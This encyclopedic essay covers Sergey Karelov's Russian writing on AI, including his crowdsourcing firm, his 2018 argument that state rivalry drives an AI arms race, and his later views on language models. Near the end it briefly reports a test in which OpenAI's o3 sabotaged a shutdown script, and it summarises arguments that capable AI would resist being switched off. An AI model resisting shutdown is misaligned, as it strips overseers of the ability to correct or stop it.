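# Sergey Karelov's Russian-language writing on AI risk

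## Who Sergey Karelov is and what his channel does

Sergey Vladimirovich Karelov is a Russian technology analyst who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. He publishes under the title "Малоизвестное интересное" ("Little-Known and Interesting") on the messaging service Telegram, the blogging site Medium and the Russian article platform Yandex Zen. He covers science, technology, business and society, and explains foreign research and debate to Russian-speaking readers. His best-documented position on AI is that rivalry between states is the main potential cause of a catastrophe.

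Karelov comes from the computer business. The contributors' note in *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* by Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues (2018) ("International and Social Consequences of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies") lists him as founder and chief technology officer of Witology, a crowdsourcing company, and chairman of the League of Independent IT Experts. Of the five contributors' entries, his is the only one that mentions neither an academic degree nor a position at a university or research institute.

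Less is recorded about his earlier career. Zonebourse's *Sergey Karelov*, a career page in a French-language business directory, lists him at Silicon Graphics, an American maker of high-performance computers, from January 2001, and at IBM, without dates. Both jobs appear under the same broad heading for senior staff, which doesn't show what he did in either. Karelov supports the first entry in his 2018 chapter, where he calls Kai-Fu Lee, the computer scientist and investor who later ran Google's business in China, a former colleague at Silicon Graphics. But Lee left the company in 1998 to set up a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing, so either Karelov joined earlier than the directory states, or he means only that both men worked for the same firm.

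### Witology

Witology sold crowdsourcing, which means giving a task to a large group of people outside the usual staff or suppliers. Karelov started the company with Alexander Oslon, a sociologist and long-time head of the Public Opinion Foundation, a Moscow polling organisation. The directory and EWDN's undated trade-press report *Russian oligarch invests in Russian crowdsourcing platform* both list the two men as founders.

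Only the directory gives the founding date of 7 April 2010, but the year is plausible. The first large Russian crowdsourcing platforms, most of them built by activists with social aims, appeared in 2010. The trade report also describes one of Witology's investors, the billionaire Mikhail Prokhorov, as owner of the New Jersey Nets. He bought the basketball team in 2010 and it became the Brooklyn Nets in 2012, which puts the investment between those years. Crowdsourcing had official support at the time. In an article for his 2012 presidential campaign, Vladimir Putin wrote that it should become normal at every level of government.

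According to EWDN, Prokhorov's ONEXIM Group and a second investor, Sputnik Group, agreed to invest $5 million in Witology for 41% and 8.94% of the shares respectively. Karelov and Oslon kept a narrow majority of 50.06%, with their intellectual property counted as part of their contribution. The deal valued the company at about $10 million. Karelov said his clients were Russian companies with tens to thousands of employees.

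The company first rented Spigit, an American platform, for a pilot project with the Russian Ministry of Education, but found it too limited. It then hired Auriga, a software outsourcing firm, to build a replacement, which had taken tens of man-years by the time of the report.

Bezzubtseva and Ignatov (2013), in *A Typology of Collaboration Platform Users*, explain how a project on the new platform worked. A client company brought a problem, and Witology opened a time-limited project on it. Participants posted ideas and commented on and rated each other's, while administrators and moderators ran the discussion. At the end, Witology chose the winning solutions and, based on the amount and quality of each participant's contributions, identified the people it considered true experts. The client therefore got a ranking of people as well as a set of proposals, and the directory lists "crowd recruiting"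 among Witology's services. A contest of this kind is attractive to a large employer because it gives people a reason to write down what they know about the company's problems, much of which is in no document.

Ignatov's later tutorial on a mathematical method for sorting data, *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017), describes projects that ran in stages, each depending heavily on the results of the one before. In one stage, participants produced counter-ideas, and the software made recommendations to keep participants active. The software was built on what the tutorial calls a socio-semantic network, roughly a map that links people to one another and to the content they exchange. Ignatov names Witology and a firm called Wikivote as the two most representative Russian companies in the field. His judgement is informed but not independent,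 since he had worked on a joint research project with Witology.

Bezzubtseva, who worked for both Witology and the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, also had access to the activity data from one project with 519 registered users. She and Ignatov excluded 15 administrators and moderators, then counted the ideas, comments and marks that each of the other 504 participants had contributed. They removed everyone who had contributed nothing, used a clustering algorithm to sort the remaining 256 into groups of similar participants, and adjusted the groups by hand.

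| Type of participant | Number | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 4 | 1% | Stood out from everyone else in activity |
| Debaters | 21 | 4% | Commented and gave marks often |
| Creators | 20 | 4% | Produced ideas; 14 of them did little else |
| Critics | 34 | 7% | Gave marks but kept out of discussions |
| Tourists | 177 | 35% | Rarely tried to take part |
| Inactives | 248 | 49% | Did nothing |

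Of the 248 inactive people, 165 never logged on after the third day. Bezzubtseva and Ignatov compare the result with the web-usability writer Jakob Nielsen's rule of thumb that 90% of an online community only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% produce most of the material. They counted 84% of the Witology participants as passive. They suggest that many people had little interest in the task and had signed up out of curiosity, because crowdsourcing was new in Russia. They also warn that they studied a single project and that other platforms may differ.

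The four celebrities and some of the debaters won or came up with winning ideas. This is weaker evidence for the method than it sounds, because Witology chose its winners partly by how much they did, so very active people were bound to do well. The study also didn't measure whether the client's problem got solved, so its figures don't test Karelov's claim to the trade press that crowdsourcing could solve problems people had thought unsolvable. The figures suggest that the platform worked less by pooling the knowledge of 500 people than by finding the few dozen who had something to offer and were willing to offer it.

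Witology's business was collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems that its members could not solve alone. Karelov also discusses this in his later writing, where the group includes machines, as in the "centaur", a human and an AI system working as one team.

### The 2018 workbook and its vocabulary

The Russian International Affairs Council, which published the 2018 volume, is a non-profit that produces practical recommendations for Russian ministries, agencies and other bodies working in foreign policy. Its president at the time was Igor Ivanov, Russia's foreign minister from 1998 to 2004. The volume is number 44 in the council's workbook series and has 60 pages. The council printed 350 copies and put the full text on its website. Karelov's chapter, "ИИ-национализм и ИИ-национализация" ("AI Nationalism and AI Nationalisation"), is 20 pages long, by far the longest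 of the five. The others cover the state of the technology, whether AI is a benefit or a threat, the future of work, and ethics and law. The council states that the opinions are the authors' own.

Karelov's intended readers here were people concerned with diplomacy and security. According to the unsigned introduction, the fear that AI will bring humanity to the edge of an apocalypse is groundless and spread by popular culture. Specialists discuss that fear as existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The introduction does describe an AI arms race as a serious danger, and it notes that treaties govern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons while military AI remains in a grey zone of international law.

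Karelov also often uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dmitry Sheftelovich, a specialist in autonomous decision systems at the Technical University of Dortmund, defines it in the opening chapter of the volume by Karelov and colleagues. He calls an algorithm "weak" AI if it solves one narrow kind of problem, such as playing chess. "Strong" AI, which he also calls AGI, has a wider range. Ideally it can do at least what an adult human can, including drawing logical conclusions and planning actions.

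Sheftelovich adds that the line between weak and strong AI moves. At the start of 2016, he writes, people believed that playing the board game Go required strong AI. That March, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated a champion player, and Go became a problem for weak AI. This shift can affect forecasts of AGI, including Karelov's. Two writers can agree about what machines do but disagree about how near AGI is because one of them no longer counts tasks that machines have mastered as progress toward it.

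In his chapter, he lists the main lines of research in the late 2010s as machine learning and pattern recognition, planning and logical inference, and expert systems, which are programs that store knowledge and answer questions from it. He gives "write a novel" as an example of a task that is hard for computers because nobody can state it precisely. He also writes that no algorithm for proving mathematical statements does much better than trying every possible chain of reasoning. Both examples are now out of date. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and agents, are trained on very large amounts of text to continue and produce text. They now write fiction at length and find proofs that mathematicians had not found.

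### Reading the channel

Karelov's chapter in the workbook is better evidence of his view of rivalry between states than his channel is, because the chapter has a fixed wording and a date, and he signed it as an author making his own case. But it came out four years before ChatGPT made large language models familiar to the public, so any conclusions he has drawn from those systems would be in his later writing, mainly the channel's posts.

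Posts need more care because a post that explains a foreign study mixes the researchers' findings with Karelov's reading of them, and a sentence quoted from it may belong to either. Often the only way to tell is to check the study. Telegram also lets channel owners edit or delete posts, so an undated quotation is weak evidence of what Karelov thought at any given time. Dates matter more for him than for a historian or a philosopher because he writes about a technology that changes from month to month, and a judgement that was reasonable in 2018 or 2023 may describe machines that nobody uses any more.

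## Why Karelov expects rivalry between states to make AI dangerous

In his chapter of the 2018 volume he wrote with colleagues, Karelov argues that states expect so much from AI that they compete for it when they could cooperate. He argues that this competition pulls private companies into the service of the state, and that the resulting arms race will probably end in a great war. Until 2018, he writes, people who discussed the dangers of AI talked about lost jobs, the law on driverless cars, cybersecurity and a revolt of the machines. He says these worries faded that year, when politicians and soldiers began to see AI as a source of national power.

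His main evidence is the national AI strategies that more than 20 countries had produced by the end of August 2018. He finds two trends in all of them. One is AI nationalism, in which a state puts its own economic and military advantage in AI above international cooperation. The other is AI nationalisation, in which a state merges the AI resources and aims of private companies with its own. But he names only China, the United States, India, the United Kingdom and France as having declared a policy of AI nationalism. All five also had military AI programmes, so his evidence is stronger for large military powers than for other countries.

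### How the race starts and ends

Karelov traces AI nationalism partly to very high expectations of AI. Governments hope that it will make almost every industry more efficient, as electricity did, and lead to new weapons and better ways to direct battles. Some military people also believe, without proof, that it could let one side escape nuclear deterrence by striking faster than its enemy. Karelov calls these hopes hypothetical, but that doesn't weaken his argument much, because a race can start as long as governments believe in the benefits.

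Karelov also points to technological entanglement, a term he takes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. International companies have mixed their interests and resources so closely in developing technology with civilian and military uses that no country fully controls its own technology. Karelov's example is the United States, where private companies lead AI development. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has placed AI research in China, Chinese investors own large stakes in promising Silicon Valley firms, and thousands of Chinese students attend the best American universities. A government that wants to protect its lead has to start cutting such ties. Karelov expected limits, and possibly bans, on AI exports, patent transfers, open publication, foreign takeovers and the movement of money and specialists.

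Much of this has happened. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, covers nearly a decade of growing American restrictions. They began when the first Trump administration blacklisted the Chinese technology company Huawei, and the second has reportedly considered banning large Chinese models. Open publication has survived better than Karelov expected. According to *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, a July 2025 letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, China owes much of its momentum to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

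Karelov traces AI nationalisation to China's example. He writes that military-civil fusion, China's strategy of joining civilian and military technology development, let the country practically catch up with the United States within a few years, and that other countries then had no choice but to do the same. He expected the Chinese way of combining state and business to spread around the world, and thought "global balkanisation" might replace globalisation.

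Countries that fall behind face what Karelov calls AI neocolonialism. They supply data to the leaders, as colonies once supplied gold and silver, and depend on the leaders' goodwill and financial help. He puts every country except the United States and China in this group, including France, Germany, India and South Korea.

He makes a partial exception for Russia, which he calls a "special outsider". He cites the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, who analysed a scenario in which countries that are behind gain an advantage in military AI. Karelov adds that Russia usually answers stronger rivals asymmetrically and still has a considerable scientific inheritance from the Soviet Union, so it might achieve something serious by combining AI with hypersonic or electronic weapons. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, disagrees and connects Russia's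 position with the concentration of political power in a small circle. The two claims are partly compatible, since a country can be far behind in AI generally and still build a dangerous weapon with it. But Karelov judges Russia by a different standard from the one he applies to France or India. If data and the merging of state and business decide who leads, a Soviet scientific inheritance shouldn't count for much.

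Karelov thinks that at some point both trends will sustain themselves, as in any arms race. Even if AI progress disappoints, he expects governments to need a lot of time and effort to overcome the inertia. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, also sees AI nationalism mainly in the growing rhetoric of an "arms race", which presents AI as a contest that only one side can win. This is close to Karelov's point about expectations, but it leaves more room for governments to change course, because they can drop rhetoric more easily than they can dismantle a weapons programme.

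Karelov sees two ways the race could end. He thinks the much more likely one is a great war, after which people would fight the next war with sticks and stones. In the other, the race speeds up AI development until it produces a "strong" AI, which removes both rivals because it doesn't need them. He compares this AI to the forester in a Russian joke who throws out two sides fighting over a forest. The English version of the chapter, Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, omits the joke and makes a weaker claim about war, calling it only the most probable outcome.

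This is the least developed part of Karelov's argument. He describes each ending in a sentence or so, and doesn't explain how the race turns into a war or why a war is more likely than the forester. His remark about nuclear deterrence suggests one route to war, since a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to act early. Sheftelovich offers another in the volume's opening chapter, where he warns that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict beyond anyone's control, and that states can't track software exports as they track cruise missile exports. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) called AI's potential effects on arms control and nonproliferation "increasingly worrisome", which supports Karelov's concern about the race but not his ranking of the endings.

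### What Karelov took from Ian Hogarth

Karelov credits the term "AI nationalism" to Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who published the essay *AI Nationalism* in June 2018. Karelov also took ideas from the essay, which argued that machine learning would destabilise relations between states and force governments to act, leading to an arms race, state support for "national champions" and barriers to foreign takeovers. Hogarth also thought the race might shorten the time to AGI, which Karelov's second ending requires.

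Hogarth also makes the colonial comparison, building on an argument by Kai-Fu Lee. Lee argued that most countries won't be able to tax the American and Chinese companies that profit from automation, so they may have to accept subsidies from one of the two powers and let its companies keep earning money from their citizens. Hogarth called this "a new kind of colonialism". Karelov puts the emphasis on data rather than tax. Hogarth's essay has a good example of Karelov's point, though Karelov doesn't use it. In March 2018 Zimbabwe agreed to send a database of its citizens' faces to the Chinese company CloudWalk. CloudWalk could use the faces to improve its algorithms, and Zimbabwe would get its facial-recognition technology.

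Karelov's own additions are mostly military. Hogarth used "arms race" mainly as a metaphor for competition between countries, with weapons as a smaller part of it, but Karelov uses the term much more literally. Hogarth also suspected that the deepest source of instability would be faster scientific research, for instance if one country used AI to build the first practical fusion reactor. Karelov's reasons for high expectations include escaping nuclear deterrence, but not faster research. He also uses "nationalisation" more broadly. Hogarth meant a state taking over key AI companies, and put this last on a list of things a state might do. Karelov also counts companies that stay private but serve the state's goals.

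The essay and the chapter differ most in their conclusions. Hogarth expected a period of AI nationalism, but hoped that AI would later become a global public good, run by something like a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He thought that strong AI industries in smaller countries such as Canada or South Korea would make this more likely. None of this appears in Karelov's chapter, where smaller countries have little influence on the outcome.

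Hogarth also quotes an objection to seeing everything through rivalry, from Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford. Ding counted Chinese-backed deals with American start-ups, which rose from 19 to 31 between 2016 and 2017, and American-backed deals with Chinese start-ups, which rose from 5 to 20. He took these ties as a sign that both countries could gain from each other's progress. Karelov sees the same kind of ties as entanglement, and as a reason for governments to cut them. Hogarth accepted Ding's point but thought that nationalism would prevail anyway. The restrictions since then suggest that Hogarth and Karelov were right about what governments would do, but don't show that governments were right to do it.

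### Was China level with the United States?

Karelov's claim that China's model forces others to copy it depends on China having caught up. He deals fairly with the contrary evidence, reproducing an index of AI potential from *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) on which China scores about half as much as the United States. The index averages four components, each of which is the average of one to three measures, mostly shares of a world total.

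| Component | Measures (China / United States) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (4% / 50%); funding for makers of programmable chips (7.6% / 42.4%) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (20% / 5.5%) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts (13.1% / 26.2%); share at a leading AI conference (20.5% / 48.4%) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies (23% / 42%); investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 (6.6% / 43.4%); investment in AI start-ups, 2017 (48% / 38%) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
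| Average | | 17.1 | 32.5 |

Karelov rounds the results to 17 and 33. The choice of equal weights makes a large difference. Without the data component, China averages 16.2 and the United States 41.5. The two countries would be level if data counted for about 64% of the index instead of 25%. Some of the figures were also old by 2018 and may have understated how fast China was moving. China had 6.6% of investment in AI companies from 2012 to 2016, but 48% of start-up investment in 2017 alone.

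Karelov prefers the finding of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In a chapter of its 2017 report, *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology*, the commission concluded that China, led by the search company Baidu, was "now on par" with the United States in AI, and cited Chinese government support and research institutes in the United States among the reasons. Karelov reprints its comparison of nine technologies, which puts the two countries at rough parity in AI, quantum information science and high-performance computing. It puts the United States ahead in four others, including biotechnology and cloud computing, and China ahead in commercial drones and exascale computing, the fastest class of supercomputers.

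He trusts this finding more because, he says, Ding's report covered only civilian AI, while the American experts also considered China's military plans. China gave AI and unmanned systems the highest priority in its weapons strategy. It wanted to skip stages of development to overtake the American military, and to use AI in its "trump card" weapons, which are meant to disable a stronger enemy by striking at its weakest points. These intentions help to predict where China might be in ten years, but not where it stood in 2018. They are also not among the criteria printed under the commission's comparison, which are the number of companies, market share, research funding, patents, publications and citations. The commission used much the same civilian measures as Ding but reached a different result.

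Karelov's examples of trump-card weapons include swarms of small drones that could disable an aircraft carrier, and missiles that sense their surroundings, make decisions and learn. He also quotes a Pentagon official on electromagnetic pulse weapons and says the official means these weapons combined with AI, although the quotation doesn't mention AI. He relies for much of the military material on Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces. Kania later wrote in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) that Chinese weapons described as autonomous or "intelligentised" built on existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that it was hard to judge how sophisticated they were.

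Overall, Ding's index is the better guide to 2018, especially because of the gap in chips. Hogarth also thought semiconductors were China's weakest point. China was catching up quickly, but Karelov doesn't show that military-civil fusion was the cause. Hogarth gave more credit to two decades of protectionism, which had let large Chinese technology companies grow at home.

Researchers also disagree about whether China's economic system suits AI at all. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that the system produces a cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices that will prevent China from leading. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, argues more narrowly that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, and that China had been slow to do this with earlier information technologies.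 If Ding is right, other countries have less reason to copy the Chinese model than Karelov thought.

### Does the side with more data win?

Karelov wrote that the United States and China were about even, but that many experts expected China to win convincingly within ten years because it collected more data. He quoted Lee as saying that deep learning is the only fundamental innovation in AI and that everything since has been adjustment. Deep learning needs data, so whoever has more of it has "most likely" already won. Karelov said China had four times as much data as the United States, but gave no source. The nearest figure in the chapter is in Ding's index, where China has 3.4 times as many mobile phone users as the United States.

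There was already evidence against this in 2018, some of it in Hogarth's essay. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 30 million moves by human players. Its successor, AlphaZero, beat AlphaGo after learning only by playing against itself. Go is a special case, because a computer can play itself endlessly and the rules always determine the winner. Still, the example shows that computing power and better algorithms can sometimes replace human data. Hogarth's list of what a country needs to lead in AI included computing power, talent, related technologies and political attention, but not data, which he discussed elsewhere.

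The prediction has two years left to run, and so far it looks wrong. The American lead has shrunk a lot, and TIME's *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (January 2026) already treats China as level with the US. But the strongest public models at the end of 2026 are American, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind. Having far more phone users did not give China the lead, partly because much of the training text for large language models comes from the open internet, where companies in both countries can collect it. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), people until recently saw the race as a matter of who had the most computing power and the better model. The bank's analysts agree with Karelov that it is a contest between two countries.

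The data argument still has supporters. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese political economist Di Dongsheng expects supremacy to depend on processing the data of billions of people and on attracting talent. Data about how people use AI may also matter more as companies build AI into more products. But this would favour whoever has the most users worldwide, which needn't be the country with the largest population or the most surveillance.

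Karelov treats China's data collection almost entirely as an advantage in the race and says little about the people whose data the state collects. Anton Kolonin, an AI developer who wrote another chapter in the volume, comes closer to discussing them. He calls China's social credit system, which rates the conduct of citizens and companies, a unique experiment whose consequences nobody yet understands.

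### Would companies be drawn into military work?

Karelov expected the large AI companies to resist nationalisation, and he gave Google as an example. About 4,000 of its 85,000 employees signed a petition against taking part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used deep learning to classify images from military drones. On 1 June 2018, Google announced that it wouldn't renew its contract. Its leaders were less opposed than the petitioners. According to Hogarth, co-founder Sergey Brin had said a week earlier that it was better for peace if the world's militaries worked with international organisations like Google than only with nationalistic defence contractors.

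Karelov describes what followed as a quick exchange between the two sides, but he gets some details wrong. On 6 June Gregory Allen, of the Center for a New American Security, published a reply to the protesters. He wrote that the ethical choice for Google's engineers was to work on "select" national-security projects, not to shun them all. Karelov's Russian translation omits "select" and "all", so Allen appears to favour such work in general. The Russian International Affairs Council restored the original wording in English.

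Karelov describes a July 2018 pledge by Elon Musk, the co-founders of DeepMind and others not to build lethal autonomous weapons. He then writes that "in August" 116 well-known AI figures signed a letter asking the United Nations to ban these weapons, and he presents the letter as an attempt to help Google. It can't have been, because his own footnote dates the letter to August 2017, nine months before Google's decision. The English version repeats the mistake.

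Karelov is most interested in the reply from Sandro Gaycken, a NATO adviser, who said that such campaigns could give authoritarian states an advantage and that the CIA should force "naive hippy developers" to understand the threat. Karelov finds it hard to imagine American specialists working wherever the military sends them, as imprisoned scientists did in Stalin's *sharashkas*, the research laboratories of the Soviet camp system. But he thinks whether this happens depends only on the level of threat, because any democracy ends where the state declares a serious danger to national security.

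Companies have since moved toward military work, as Karelov expected, but mainly because of money and competition rather than the compulsion he predicted. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise from its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That July the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

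A dispute in February 2026 was closer to his description. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using the company's products and declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The government did put pressure on a private company in the name of national security, but Anthropic could still refuse and challenge the decision in court, which no one in a *sharashka* could do.

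### Kolonin's different fear

The other contributors to the 2018 volume agree with Karelov more about the arms race than about its consequences. Even the introduction, which dismisses apocalyptic fears, accepts that states are too tempted by better weapons to take humanitarian concerns seriously. Kolonin also lists an arms race among the dangers. His concern about the machines themselves is greater than that expressed in the introduction, and his reasons for it don't depend on rivalry between states.

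Kolonin fears systems that can set their own goals. They might choose goals that conflict with human ones, and their speed and ability to predict events would give them a better chance of achieving those goals. The threat could come from an industrial or household system as well as from a weapon. He thinks researchers haven't fully understood its scale. In Karelov's second ending, by contrast, strong AI is a product of the arms race, so stopping the race would at least delay it. If Kolonin is right, peace between the United States and China would leave much of the danger in place.

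He still doesn't want to stop the development of strong AI, which he considers inevitable if civilisation survives. In the very long run he sees it as humanity's salvation, because only non-biological forms of information could outlive the Solar System. For now he proposes an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with checks on compliance, and public funding for AI whose decisions people can understand. He also wants developers to learn to control the goals of these systems as well as their actions, and governments to open important algorithms to independent audit.

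Karelov proposes no remedies in his chapter. If he is right about how states behave, Kolonin's ban is unlikely to succeed, because each government would suspect the others of cheating and have trouble checking what their software can do. Sheftelovich reports that UN talks had produced no binding commitments by early 2018, partly because countries couldn't agree on what an autonomous weapon was and didn't want to give up a promising technology.

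## Karelov on language models, AGI and people who live with algorithms

In his later writing Karelov treats large language models as a non-human, "alien" kind of intelligence. He means that these systems are intelligent but that nobody can place them on the scale people use for one another, where a professor ranks above a schoolchild. He doesn't mean that they are hostile. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh (2022) make the fullest scholarly use of his channel in *Cognitive Dimension of Security*, a translation of a 2021 Russian article. Because it predates ChatGPT and deals with social networks and apps, it can't show how he argued for the alien-intelligence claim, how he presented Western arguments about extinction, or why he favours centaurs. The arguments on those subjects have to come from other writers.

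### Why a language model might count as alien

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes a similar claim in *The space of minds* (2025). He writes that the space of possible intelligences is large, and that animal intelligence, the only kind people have ever known, is a single point in it. Natural selection shaped animals to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, which gave them strong innate drives. A language model, which never faces hunger or injury, first learns to continue human text, and its developers then reward it for answers that people like or that a computer can check.

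Language models make different kinds of mistakes from people. Someone who can prove a hard theorem can also count the letters in a word, because people learn to count long before they learn to prove theorems. Language models have often managed the harder task but failed the easier one. So a model's success at one task is weaker evidence about its other abilities than the same success would be for a person.

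Language models learn human concepts, arguments and prejudices from human writing, so they are much closer to us than an intelligence that had never encountered human language. This is a good reason not to take "alien" too literally, but it concerns what the models know more than how they work. A model can give human reasons for an answer without having used those reasons to reach it.

The Russian philosopher Igor Mikhailov asks whether language models carry out processes that do the same job as thinking. He argues that thinking doesn't require consciousness, and that consciousness wouldn't be enough to verify that a system thinks. He therefore disagrees with people who would deny the first half of the claim, that these systems are intelligent, because the systems aren't conscious. If he is right, Karelov can call a model intelligent without saying anything about its inner life.

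In *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, Dolgikh (2024) looks for the point at which artificial and human intelligence would start to diverge. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a summary of the paper, says that autonomous systems might evolve their own goals and values, which would open an "evolutionary gap" between them and natural intelligence. The argument also assumes that the systems direct their own development. At present, companies keep the models that customers will pay for, so the selection pressure is still largely human.

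The abstract of *Why we compare Artificial Intelligence Functions and Human Intelligence Capabilities* proposes that AI research, including work on trust in AI, would move faster if researchers stopped comparing AI with people. The paper traces the habit to theories of mind and communication, to language and to psychological tendencies. But this is a hypothesis, and some comparisons are unavoidable. For example, a hospital deciding whether to use an AI system needs to know whether the system reads scans better than the staff do, but it doesn't need to decide whether the system's mind resembles a doctor's.

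### Goodhart's law and forecasts of AGI

The usual threshold for AGI, the abilities of an adult human, is awkward for a non-human intelligence. A model could be far better than people at mathematics and still fall short because of some ordinary skill. By the time it reached human level in every skill, it would be well beyond that level in most of them. Forecasts can therefore differ by years depending on whether the forecaster requires the model's average ability or its weakest one to reach human level.

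In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that AGI is so contested that focusing on it undermines researchers' ability to choose effective goals. Even people who avoid the term still have to measure progress, which has its own pitfall.

Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several ways this happens.

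The simplest is selection on noise. Suppose a test score *M* is the sum of real ability *G* and an unrelated error *X*, both normally distributed. If a model scores *k* points above the average, its expected advantage in ability is

*k* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*X*)).

When error accounts for half the variation in test scores, a model that scores 20 points ahead is on average only 10 points ahead in ability. This happens even when nobody has cheated, because picking the top scorer also selects for luck.

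In other cases, the link between score and ability holds only within the ordinary range, someone games the test, or the score never caused the ability, so raising the score doesn't improve the ability. The first case matters most for the alien-intelligence claim. A bar exam predicts whether a person can practise law because people who pass it nearly always have skills that the exam doesn't test, such as remembering what a client said last week, but a machine can pass without those skills.

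In April 2025, for example, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a leaderboard on which users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. Meta's entry therefore combined two of the problems, tuning a model to win votes and taking many chances at a lucky score.

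Such cases suggest that AGI is further off than leaderboard scores imply. But a test designed for people can also understate what a machine can do, because it can miss abilities that no person has, such as working on a thousand copies of a problem at once. Goodhart's law is a reason to trust scores less, since they can overstate or understate ability, but it isn't a reason to expect AGI later.

The podcast host Tom Reed does use it to argue about timing. Many people expect a superintelligence able to do everything soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, because each generation will build a better successor. Reed thinks progress would run short of "signal", meaning reliable information about whether a new model is really better. Brilliant systems in a data centre cut off from the world would end up improving their scores rather than their abilities, which he calls a "Goodhart Singularity".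 This is plausible for skills such as diplomacy, which can only really be tested slowly and outside the data centre, but much less so for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. The shortage of signal also matters less if skills learned on checkable problems carry over well to others.

### Extinction, and a sceptic's nearer dangers

Karelov was one of several writers who brought the Western debate about AI and extinction to Russian readers. In 2023 Alexei Semenov, a mathematician and member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, published a review of the main public documents expressing concern about AI. He set them within a more hopeful story, in which each revolution in information technology extends the human personality. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked for a pause in training of at least six months. Denis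 Tulinov, who also runs a Telegram channel, argued in *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot* that it made no sense to stop training ChatGPT and similar models. Critics use "stochastic parrot" to mean a language model that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

In his 2018 chapter, Karelov began with governments, and he treated a strong AI that sweeps humans aside as the less likely of two endings. The usual Western argument for extinction risk starts from the AI itself. It holds that a very capable system with goals even slightly different from ours would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whoever had built it.

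Aleksandr Khomyakov, an invited speaker at a seminar at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, said that a machine uprising was impossible at the current level of AI and joked about our irons rising up to singe us, according to HSE University's undated report *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising*. He compared the careless use of AI to buying radioactive cosmetics in the early 20th century. He thought the danger was that people would adopt AI before they understood what it did.

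His examples were mostly practical. A doctor might trust a wrong reading of an X-ray, or an automated filter might misunderstand a frightened caller to the emergency services. After some fatal accidents with driverless cars, the training turned out not to have included ambulances, overturned vans or parked fire engines. This last example also supports Karelov's claim about non-human intelligence, because a person who has never seen an overturned van will still brake for one.

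Khomyakov said AI systems are at most 95% accurate and asked whether anyone would accept a 5% chance of error when lives were at stake. No single figure fits every system and task, and the useful comparison is with the error rate of the doctor or dispatcher the system would replace. But the objection has more force when a system acts in many steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the result, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time.

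Khomyakov also feared that one talented programmer could control bots sending thousands of messages a second, and that people would withdraw into virtual worlds with AI companions. Diana Gasparyan, a researcher at the laboratory that hosted the seminar, doubted that people would withdraw this way because she thought conversation with an AI wasn't interesting enough. Companion chatbots have since attracted millions of users, so Khomyakov judged this danger better than she did. He didn't want a ban because he thought it could hold back the field.

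Khomyakov's scepticism was about present-day AI. He accepted that AI could become a major threat once a system had a model of itself, because it could then refuse instructions and decide independently, and he wanted safeguards before that happened. But AI may start refusing instructions without such a clear turning point. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American safety group, reported that in 7 of 100 test runs OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, although it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial and the behaviour was far from an uprising, but the result makes Khomyakov's division between badly trained AI today and disobedient AI later hard to maintain, because a model that ignores an instruction to stop is also badly trained.

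Khomyakov and Karelov agree more about the nearer dangers than the contrast between irons and world war suggests, since both think the problem is mainly what people do with AI. Khomyakov writes about doctors, programmers and employers, while Karelov writes about two governments that each fear the other's weapons. Better testing would help with most of Khomyakov's cases but would do little about the governments' fear of each other.

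### Algocognitive culture

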